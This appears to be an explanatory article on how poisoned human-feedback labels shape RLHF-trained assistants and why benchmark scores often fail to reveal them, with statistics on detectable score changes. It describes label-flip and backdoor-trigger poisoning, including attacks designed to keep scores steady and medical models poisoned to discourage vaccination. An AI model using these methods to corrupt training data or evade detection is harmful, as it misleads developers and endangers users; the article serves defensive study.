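# Detecting Poisoned Human-Feedback Labels from Benchmark Scores

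## How preference labels shape an assistant and how they can be corrupted

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start as language models, which learn to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then use human feedback to shape how the model answers people, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The feedback usually consists of preference labels, which people create by reading two answers to the same prompt and recording which one is better. Wrong labels enter the data through haste, faulty software and mistakes. People who want to change the assistant's behaviour can also plant wrong labels on purpose, which security researchers call poisoning.

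A team that has trained a model on a batch of human feedback may later have to decide whether to discard the batch and train again, perhaps because a supplier cannot explain where part of it came from. Suppose the model does as well on the usual benchmarks as its predecessor. Whether the unchanged scores are good enough evidence that the data is sound depends on what a label does to the assistant during training and on what each benchmark score averages over.

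### From one label to a trained assistant

A typical label might compare two answers to a request for a singer's home address. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) prints such a pair from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. One answer refuses and calls the request illegal and unethical. The other gives an address but warns that it may be out of date. The dataset labels the refusal as preferred.

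The people who make these comparisons are often contractors. To train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 of them through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company ScaleAI, after a screening test (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Each labeler ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and every pair in the ranking became a preference label. A single careless or dishonest ranking of nine answers can therefore spoil up to 36 labels.

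The labels then serve to train a reward model, which is a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced so that it puts out one number, a score r for an answer to a given prompt. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(A) - r(B)))}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. The difference in favour of the preferred answer is the reward margin, and it equals the logarithm of the odds that a labeler will choose that answer. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all labels of

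$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{preferred answer beats rejected answer})$$

Suppose that early in training the reward model gives the refusal 1.5 and the address 0.5. The margin is 1, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If someone had swapped the preferred and rejected answers (a label flip), the same scores would give a P of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. A label's pull on the margin is proportional to 1 − P, so the flipped label pulls in the wrong direction with a strength of 0.73, while the correct one pulls in the right direction with only 0.27. This imbalance grows during training. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the dataset and found an average margin of 9.16 for the singer's address, which puts P at 0.9999. At that point the correct label has almost no pull left, while a flipped copy would pull at nearly full strength. Other correct labels on similar prompts hold the score in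 place, so a flip has more effect the fewer labels there are on a subject.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty subtracts from the reward as the assistant drifts away from the model it started from:

$$\text{reward} = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

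Here π(y | x) is the probability that the assistant gives answer y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on 33,000 prompts and ran this stage on 31,000 prompts for which they used no human labels. The reward model's errors, as well as what it learned correctly, therefore affect how the assistant answers requests that no labeler judged. Optimisation can also magnify those errors. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split Anthropic's data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised an assistant against one of them. Beyond about 150,000 training samples, the two models' scores diverged, and the assistant scored higher on the one used to train it.

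Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the assistant's own probabilities can play its part. The implicit reward of an answer is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the assistant has become to write it than the frozen starting copy. With this reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss for one label is

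$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with a weight that grows the more the implicit rewards contradict the label. At the outset the assistant and its frozen copy are identical, so every label carries the same weight. Later, labels that fit the general pattern lose weight and labels that go against it gain, flips among them.

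Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on votes, each a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, instead of pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *KTO* because such data is cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. It is named after two psychologists who described how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In KTO the reference point z is an estimate of how far the assistant has drifted overall from its starting copy. If s is an answer's log-ratio, log(π/π_start), a thumbs-up earns the value σ(β(s − z)) and a thumbs-down σ(β(z − s)). Training maximises the average value, with adjustable weights for the two kinds of vote. The curve is flat at both ends, so a vote that strongly conflicts with what the assistant already does has little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage because such votes may be mistakes, but they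 concede that KTO can also ignore votes that are correct and hard to learn. DPO gives conflicting labels close to its maximum weight, so the same bad data can do different damage under the two methods. Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that when labels on the same pair disagree, the best solution under DPO can make the minority's answer more likely than the majority's, if the majority is small enough and the starting model favoured the minority's answer strongly enough.

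### What the scores average over

When people say a model's scores have not changed, they may mean any of five aggregate scores. An aggregate score is one number that averages results over many items.

| Score | Success on one item | What the average runs over |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | The reward model gives the labeler's preferred answer the higher score | Preference labels held back from training, usually from the same labelers |
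| Reward-model benchmark, such as RewardBench | The reward model gives a verified better answer the higher score | Test prompts in several subject sections |
| Capability test, such as MMLU | The assistant picks the correct answer | Exam questions from many academic subjects |
| Chat win rate | A human or AI judge prefers the assistant's answer to a rival's | Everyday prompts, and the tastes of the judges |
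| Safety test | The assistant declines a harmful request or answers a harmless one | A fixed list of such requests |

Pairwise accuracy is measured directly against the labels, so it shares their faults. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, put its ceiling on the older public test sets at 60 to 70%, because the labelers disagreed with one another. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.4% accuracy on labelers whose data had trained the reward model and 69.6% on other labelers. Pairwise accuracy can also miss corruption. If a team randomly splits a suspect batch into training and test labels, both sets will contain flipped labels, and a reward model that has learned the flips will be marked correct for reproducing them.

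RewardBench avoids this by using pairs in which one answer is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or factual error in the other. Its 2,985 pairs fall into four sections: 358 on chat, 456 on harder chat, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning. The total score weights these sections equally and gives half as much weight to a fifth section, made of older preference test sets. A pair in the chat section therefore moves the total about four times as much as an average pair in the reasoning section. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts in six domains and takes the plain average of the six scores. In five of the domains, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

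A high benchmark score for the reward model does not guarantee a good assistant. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their newer benchmark correlate strongly with results when the reward model only picks the best of several finished answers. In RLHF, however, they found that the top-scoring reward model may do badly if it was not built from the same base model as the assistant.

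Capability tests reflect the feedback even less directly. Ethayarajh and colleagues took one starting model and one preference dataset and varied only the training method. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, stayed between 57.1% and 58.6% across every variant in their tables, while scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, ranged from 36.5% to 54.0%. One altered version of KTO lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, to 6.1%, yet the same model scored 57.3% on MMLU. A steady MMLU score is therefore weak evidence about what happened during preference training, because MMLU mostly measures what the model learned before any labeler was involved.

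Win rates are closer to what users notice. AlpacaFarm has a language model judge the assistant's answers against those of a reference model, and Chatbot Arena collects choices from the public. Ouyang and colleagues had their own labelers compare InstructGPT with the older GPT-3 on customers' prompts, and InstructGPT won 85% of the time. More than half of those prompts called for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering, which make up most capability tests. But a win rate averages over whatever people request, so subjects that seldom come up barely affect it. Safety tests have a different weakness, because many combine two opposite errors in one score. The safety section of RewardBench includes 154 prompts that should be refused and 250 harmless ones that contain alarming words. An average over both can stay the same while the model gets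 better on one kind and worse on the other.

### Who can corrupt the labels, and what they change

Two questions sort the cases: who had access to the data, and what they altered.

Paid labelers have the most direct access to the labels, and a few of them may supply most of the data. Bai and colleagues report that roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of their data, an average of about 4% each. The team vetted these workers by the quality of their conversations but did not filter them by label quality. A dishonest labeler can usually change only which of two given answers is marked as better. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes this as arguably the most realistic scenario.

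A data supplier can do more, because it can rewrite the prompts and answers as well as the labels. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out in *PoisonBench* that developers who rely on outside annotators, or on another company's language model, usually lack a full record of how their preference data was produced. Users of a deployed assistant can only write prompts and cast votes. Developers collect data from all of these groups. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6, a model from 2026, lists third-party partners, users and human trainers among the sources of training data.

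A software bug can corrupt labels accidentally. When Bai and colleagues collected data on harmful behaviour, they had crowdworkers provoke the assistant and pick the *more harmful* of its two answers. On ordinary tasks, the workers picked the more helpful answer, so the harmfulness labels have to be reversed before the two collections are merged. The main dataset held about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, so a script that skipped the reversal would leave 31% of the labels inverted, all of them in the harmlessness data.

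Wrong labels that arise without intent are called label noise. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) models random error by flipping each label with the same probability, whatever the pair is about, though the forgotten reversal shows that unintended errors need not be random. An attacker flips particular labels, or alters particular answers, so that the assistant learns, for example, to favour a product or to comply with a type of request it should decline. The attacker may also tie the behaviour to a trigger, such as a word, phrase or topic in the prompt, so that the assistant behaves normally on all other prompts. Security researchers call the result a backdoor. Fu and colleagues tested both altered answers and switched labels tied to a trigger, and measured each model with and without the trigger.

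These differences decide which defences apply. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists half a dozen methods for training on a fixed dataset that contains random noise or has shifted from the conditions of use, but identifies a lack of methods for deliberate flips meant to produce a chosen behaviour. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains that an attacker who can only flip labels in a fixed dataset is limited to the pairs already there, and that the effect of a flip on the finished assistant is harder to predict than the effect of a falsified numerical reward.

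### Why honest labelers disagree

Preference datasets contain conflicting labels even before anyone poisons them. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that their screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers. *HREF* (2024) reports average agreement of 67.0% across 11 kinds of task, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3%, even though its annotators were native English speakers with a university degree and excellent records on a survey platform.

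Some of the disagreement comes from the question labelers are asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 61.65% agreement when labelers gave one overall verdict. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Labelers also have habits that lead them to pick the worse answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says they favor long answers, trust fluent but wrong ones, and let their standards drift over time. Sometimes two labelers disagree and both are right. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on earlier research to argue that disagreement can reflect an ambiguous text or a real difference in values, which a dataset with one winner per pair cannot represent.

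The rate at which labelers agree gives a rough estimate of their error rate, if we assume that every pair has one right answer and that each labeler independently picks it with the same probability q. Two labelers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 72.6% corresponds to a q of 0.84, or 16% wrong labels, and 63% corresponds to about a quarter wrong. These assumptions are crude, because much disagreement is not error, but a separate finding on Anthropic's data is close to the second figure. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the data and found that, for about 25% of the training pairs, the models on average still scored the rejected answer higher. When they reversed the labels on the worst fifth of the data and trained on them again, accuracy improved.

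Tampering adds to the errors already in the labels. If a quarter of the labels are wrong and an attacker flips a random 5% of all labels, the share of wrong labels rises only to 27.5%, because some flips correct labels that were already wrong. If the attacker flips only correct labels, the share rises to 30%. Either way, the newly wrong labels are a small minority of the wrong ones, so a check that only looks for labels that conflict with the reward model will mostly find honest mistakes.

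The same person can score near-identical items very differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets in which people had scored prompts or answers on a 100-point scale. When the same person had scored near-identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in the other. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

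Such inconsistencies do not cancel out. In the dataset on harm, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, so they judged the same kind of material more leniently. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Labels can therefore lean towards permissiveness even without an attacker. The raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not have screened these people out in advance.

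## The smallest change a benchmark score can show

Benchmark scores, like labels, vary for reasons other than poisoning. A model that scores 60% on one set of 100 exam questions could easily score 55% or 65% on another set of the same difficulty, and retraining it on the same data gives another score. Before a team interprets a changed or unchanged score, it should work out the smallest change the benchmark can detect.

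### The error in one score

Suppose a model answers a randomly chosen item correctly with probability p. The item then adds either 1 or 0 to the number of correct answers, and the variance of that contribution is p(1 − p). The variances of independent items add up, so the total for n items has a variance of np(1 − p). Accuracy is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and p:

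$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that scores 60%, the standard error is about 4.9 percentage points with 100 items, 1.5 with 1,000, and 0.4 with the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. This applies even when a team runs the same questions every time, because the team wants to know how the assistant will handle requests that are not on the list. If the model also gives the same answers every time, its score on the list is exact, but that score is still only an estimate of how well it will handle other requests.

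The formula also assumes that the items are independent. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Scores from an AI judge, the usual source of chat win rates, carry a further error because the verdicts depend on the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In tests on safety and political ideology, Messing (*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, 2026) found that standard errors that ignored these choices were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding items does not remove this error, because the same judge scores them all.

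### Comparing two models

Suppose an old and a new model each answer their own random set of n items. The variances add again, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one score. By convention, analysts call a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces one that large only 5% of the time. A true drop of that size would be missed half the time, since the measured drop is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true drop must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. At 60% accuracy, that is roughly 19 points with 100 items, 6 with 1,000 and 1.6 with MMLU.

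Usually both models answer the same items, and then the team can do better by comparing them item by item. Some questions are easy for both models and others are hard for both. With separate sets, one model may be lucky and draw the easier questions. With a shared set that luck cancels out, and only the items on which the models differ matter. Let b be the share of items that only the old model gets right, and c the share that only the new one gets right. The change in accuracy is c − b, and its standard error is

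$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (c-b)^2}{n}}$$

If the two models' successes were unrelated, they would differ on 48% of items at 60% accuracy, and the formula would give the same result as before. Real models differ on fewer items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the paired variance per item is close to p(1 − p), which here means they differ on about 24% of items. Two versions of one assistant may differ on even fewer, so the table includes 10% as an example. It gives the smallest drop, in points, that a team has an 80% chance of detecting at 60% accuracy.

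| Items | Separate item sets | Same items, models differ on 24% | Same items, models differ on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 14,042 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Models trained in similar ways can still disagree on many items. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of five sizes ten times each, varying only the random choices made in training. Runs of the same size generally had similar accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two runs with 60% accuracy agreed to that degree on which items they got right, one would be right and the other wrong on 24% of items. These models were trained from scratch, however, and two assistants built on the same pre-trained model should agree more.

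A paired comparison can reveal a change that looks trivial in the average. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), flipping 10% of a reward model's training labels lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 points, but a paired comparison showed a clear effect.

Models disagree partly because a language model usually picks its words at random from a range of likely ones, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Averaging several attempts per question reduces this error. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models at 50% accuracy has to reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and only 2 to 4 if the paired comparison also averages repeated attempts. A drop has to be about 40% larger than these thresholds for a team to have an 80% chance of catching it. On very small tests, a single attempt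 is very unreliable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between attempts for nine models that each took several maths tests 20 times. One question on the smaller tests was worth 2.5 to 3.3 points.

Miller advises against removing the randomness by making the model always choose its most likely word, because this changes the behaviour under test and can leave a larger error than averaging would.

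### What retraining does on its own

A significant difference between two models may come from randomness in training rather than from their data. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which the software generates from a starting number called the seed, so two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different models. Wang tested pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, more pairs differed significantly than chance would explain, while on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, fewer did.

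The results of preference training also vary from seed to seed, and some methods may vary more than others. *CaveBench* (2026) tests physical reasoning with questions that involve one to six events. It reports two KTO runs that scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, and 35.0% and 41.5% on the same 200 four-event questions. Two runs of SimPO, a relative of DPO, both scored 57.2% overall, but one scored two points higher than the other on four-event questions and 1.5 points lower on three-event questions.

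*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports the largest variation. In three training runs that differed only in seed, a model trained to reason in Greek scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. The low run did badly on logic and left out the requested answer line on 41% of items, against 10% and 3% for the others. Before running this test, Kirouane and Petrocheilos had built five new datasets in response to differences smaller than the gap between these seeds.

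If the seed alone gives scores a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 σ, and a drop must be about 4σ to have an 80% chance of being detected. That is 2 points if σ is 0.5 points, and more than 17 if σ is 4.4 points, as in the Greek runs. A longer benchmark does not remove this error, because a seed can shift the answers to many questions together, but more training runs reduce it. With k runs of each version, the detectable drop shrinks to 4σ/√k. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per version, and a 3.2-point effect about 40, both more than they had the resources to run.

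Two or three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, and few teams will pay for ten. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten language models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their seed. The standard deviation was 0.2 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 items, but 1.1 on HumanEval and 2.2 on COPA, a reasoning test with 100 items. Scores also varied more on the smaller benchmark in *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), where a small Google model that reasoned before answering varied by 0.1 points on MMLU and by 1.0 on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with 198 questions.

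A single run may be enough to estimate the variation between seeds, which would take less compute than repeated runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters and found that the variation between seeds closely tracked the score's variation across the last saved versions of one run. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the last 30 saved versions ranged over 1.7 points. All of those models were in pre-training, so the relation still needs to be checked for a short run of DPO or KTO.

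### Watching many benchmarks

A team that follows 20 benchmarks will often see a statistically significant change in at least one of them by chance. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) points out that 60 tests should produce about three false alarms.

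The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 20 tests, this raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors. The drop that a team has an 80% chance of detecting rises from 2.8 to 3.9 standard errors. When several models answer the same items, the test results are correlated, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares methods that use this correlation to make a less severe correction.

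All of these methods guard against false positives, but every correction also makes real damage easier to miss, which is the worse error for a team looking for poisoned data. Such a team is better off testing again whenever a drop is significant before correction, because a drop that arose by chance will rarely repeat. The new test can use new items on the same subject and, if the budget allows, a second training run.

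A model's true score may have changed even when a test finds no significant change. If two models differ on 24% of 1,000 items and end up with identical scores, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still extends 3 points either way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a method that accounts for this. The analyst decides in advance the largest change that would not matter, and accepts two versions as equivalent only if the data rule out anything larger. Comparing the model with itself shows how often the test raises a false alarm, and comparing it with versions that have a known change shows whether the test can detect one. In the example above, ruling out a one-point change would take about 9,200 items, even if the measured difference were exactly zero.

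In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) used 22,561 test pairs, enough to meet such a standard. They found that three ways of softening the training labels changed a reward model's pairwise accuracy by less than one point but shrank its average reward margin by 10 to 18%.

### How an average dilutes local damage

So far the calculation has treated a drop as if it affected every item alike. Tampering usually aims at one subject or one kind of request. Suppose it affects a share q of the items and lowers accuracy on them by d. If the old accuracy was p₁ on those items and p₀ on the rest, the new average is

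$$(1-q)\,p_0 + q\,(p_1 - d) = \text{old average} - qd$$

With q = 0.5% and d = 80 points, the assistant is nearly useless on the affected items, but the average falls by only 0.4 points.

On MMLU, 0.5% is 70 questions, and the damaged model answers 56 fewer of them correctly. Suppose the old and new models also differ on 10% of all questions for unrelated reasons. On those 1,400 or so questions, one model would lead the other by at least 37 by chance in about a third of comparisons. The loss of 56 answers is only 1.5 standard errors, so the team would detect it about three times in ten. Detecting it 80% of the time would take a benchmark of about 49,000 questions, and halving q would quadruple that number. But 20 questions on the affected subject would be enough to detect the damage, because a fall from 18 correct answers to 2 is much too large to attribute to chance.

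When a benchmark weights its sections, as RewardBench does, q is the share of the weight rather than of the items. If a model gets ten more pairs wrong in RewardBench's small chat section, its total score falls by about 0.6 points.

A small improvement elsewhere can cancel the drop. Teams buy feedback to improve the assistant, and a general gain of 0.4 points would leave the average in the example unchanged. Some poisoned datasets have even raised a benchmark score.

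Averaging several benchmarks reduces noise, but it also dilutes a drop on any one of them. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three runs that differed only in the last tenth of their training data had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.9 points on single benchmarks, but only 0.1 on the average of ten. A three-point drop on one of the ten would lower that average by 0.3 points. Developers also remove noisy benchmarks. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, describes dropping benchmarks that were too noisy for making decisions and excluding others from the average when their noise dominated it. Heineman and colleagues likewise recommend filtering out parts of a benchmark whose noise is large compared with the spread between models. This is sensible for choosing between training recipes, but it is likely to remove a short test on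 a narrow subject, which may be the only test that covers what an attacker changed.

If no item tests the planted behaviour, q is zero, and adding more such items only narrows the confidence interval around a change of zero. A benchmark may also miss a trigger that occurs in ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it. An item can also contain the trigger without affecting the score, because the scoring measures something else. For example, a model that picks the right letter on MMLU and then recommends a product gets full marks.

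### When the test labels come from the same batch

Pairwise accuracy has a problem of its own, because a faulty label counts as the right answer. Suppose a reward model truly prefers the better answer in a share a of the test pairs, and someone has flipped a random share e of the test labels. The model gets credit when it is right and the label is intact, and also when it is wrong and the label is flipped:

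$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

With a = 70% and e = 10%, the first case contributes 63% and the second 3%, so the model appears to score 66%. Label errors multiply the score's distance from 50%, the level of random guessing, by 1 − 2e, and they shrink any difference between two models by the same factor. At a flip rate of 10%, a true gap of 3 points appears as 2.4, and detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many pairs as it would with error-free labels. At 25%, the rough error rate derived in the first section for Anthropic's crowdworkers, it takes four times as many.

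A benchmark score of 66% could therefore come from a model that is right 66% of the time and tested on clean labels, right 70% of the time with a tenth of the labels flipped, or right 77% of the time with a fifth flipped. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses the same formula for the probability of a recorded preference. Its method fits the underlying scores on four-fifths of the comparisons and estimates the flip rate on the rest. This relies on the flips being random and equally likely in both directions, but an attacker has no reason to flip labels that way.

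A team can narrow down the explanations by scoring both the old and the new reward model on both the old and the new test labels. If the new model scores as well as the old one on the old labels, and both score worse on the new labels, the cause is probably the new test set, which may have wrong labels or harder pairs.

Systematic corruption can raise measured accuracy instead. Suppose 10% of the pairs concern one subject, and every label on that subject is flipped in both the training and test data. The reward model learns to prefer the worse answer on 95% of those pairs, and it is right on 70% of the remaining pairs. Its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 95%, or 72.5%, while its true accuracy is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 5%, or 63.5%. The corrupted model appears 2.5 points better than one that is right on 70% of all pairs, because a consistent rule is easier to learn than the mixed judgements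 of honest labelers.

Cleaning labels in good faith can create the same agreement between model and test. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels in two public datasets, then reversed every label that the model disagreed with, 25% in one dataset and 20% in the other, and used the result as the ground truth for all its experiments. The reversals seem to have corrected more labels than they spoiled, since DPO on the new labels produced better assistants than DPO on the originals. But that reward model would score 100% on the new labels because they were changed to match its preferences, including any planted preference it had learned.

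## What poisoned training examples did to scores in supervised learning

The change in a benchmark score depends on how the wrong examples affect the model during training. Researchers first measured this in supervised learning, where every training example includes the answer the model should give, such as the name of the object in a photograph or the text an assistant should write.

### Random errors among many classes

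In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained image classifiers on correctly labelled pictures mixed with growing numbers of randomly labelled ones, then tested the classifiers on clean labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their best network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, another network reached 85% with ten random labels per clean one.

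MNIST has ten classes, so a random label is correct a tenth of the time. At 100 random labels per clean one, the right digit therefore makes up 10.9% of the labels and each wrong digit 9.9%. That one-point lead is enough for the network to learn the right digit, because the errors are spread across nine wrong digits and mostly cancel out when training averages over many examples. The network needs more clean data as the noise grows. Reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 clean labels at ten random labels per clean one, and 10,000 at fifty. When Rolnick and colleagues concentrated the errors on particular classes, accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong class was about as frequent as the right one.

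A preference label has only one wrong value, so its errors cannot spread out in this way. If a share e of the labels is wrong and the errors fall evenly on the other classes, the right answer leads each wrong one by

$$1 - e - \frac{e}{K-1}$$

where K is the number of classes. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the lead is 72 percentage points for ten classes but only 50 for two. It vanishes when e reaches (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that with enough data, certain networks can learn the best possible classifier at any noise level below this threshold.

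If a quarter of preference labels are wrong at random, the error rate is still well below the 50% threshold. But the threshold also applies within each subject, and flips concentrated on a small subject can push its error rate above 50% while the overall rate stays low. Rolnick and colleagues limited their conclusions to non-adversarial errors.

### From lowering accuracy to preserving it

The first researchers to study deliberate label flips wanted to do visible damage. Their usual target was the support vector machine, an older method that separates two classes by drawing a boundary between them. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes how Biggio and colleagues flipped labels in 2011, both at random and by design, and found that well-chosen flips harmed even learners built to resist them. Xiao and Eckert searched for the flips that would maximise the classification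 error, according to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017). *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) also looked for the most damaging flips, and proposed a way to find and correct flipped labels. Accuracy on a clean test set is a good way to detect attacks like these, because the attacker is trying to lower it.

Someone who wants to change how a deployed assistant behaves has reason to avoid lowering its scores, because a drop might prompt the developer to discard the data. Much of the later work on such attacks concerns instruction tuning, in which developers train a language model on example requests paired with good answers. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat a phrase of their choice as negative.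 *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) contrasts attacks meant to lower benchmark scores with its own attack on open-ended answers, which have no single correct version to score against. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) still describes instruction tuning as vulnerable, especially when the examples come from human annotators or open collections.

### Medical models that kept their exam scores

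In January 2025, Alber and colleagues at New York University reported in *Nature Medicine* that standard medical benchmarks failed to expose models trained on misinformation. According to the technology news site TechSpot, the team chose 60 medical topics and had GPT-3.5 write false articles about them. The team then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in The Pile, a public collection of training text, with these articles. The resulting models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects.

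The team then reduced the share of poisoned data. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes their result for vaccines, where replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (word fragments), or 0.001%, led to a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content". The quote doesn't specify whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. A starting rate of 10% would rise to about 10.5% in the first case and 14.8% in the second. TechSpot reports that the corrupted models performed comparably to clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. Dilution probably doesn't fully explain the similar scores, since the harm spread beyond the targeted topics. The format of the tests may also have hidden the harm.

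Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) published enough numbers in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* to check a claim that scores did not change. They trained copies of GPT-4o on answers about hospital patients. The poisoned answers argued against COVID-19 vaccination, added a dangerous drug combination or ordered unnecessary tests. The table compares each poisoned model with one trained on sound answers for the same task. The second column gives behaviour on about 200 new patient notes, and the last three give accuracy on public medical benchmarks. All figures are percentages, with the clean model first.

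| Poisoned task | Behaviour on patient notes | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Recommends the vaccine: 99.5 → 20.4 | 81.9 → 78.9 | 73.6 → 69.9 | 64.3 → 62.3 |
| Medication | Recommends the dangerous combination: 0.5 → 60.2 | 80.8 → 80.2 | 73.1 → 71.7 | 67.7 → 61.2 |
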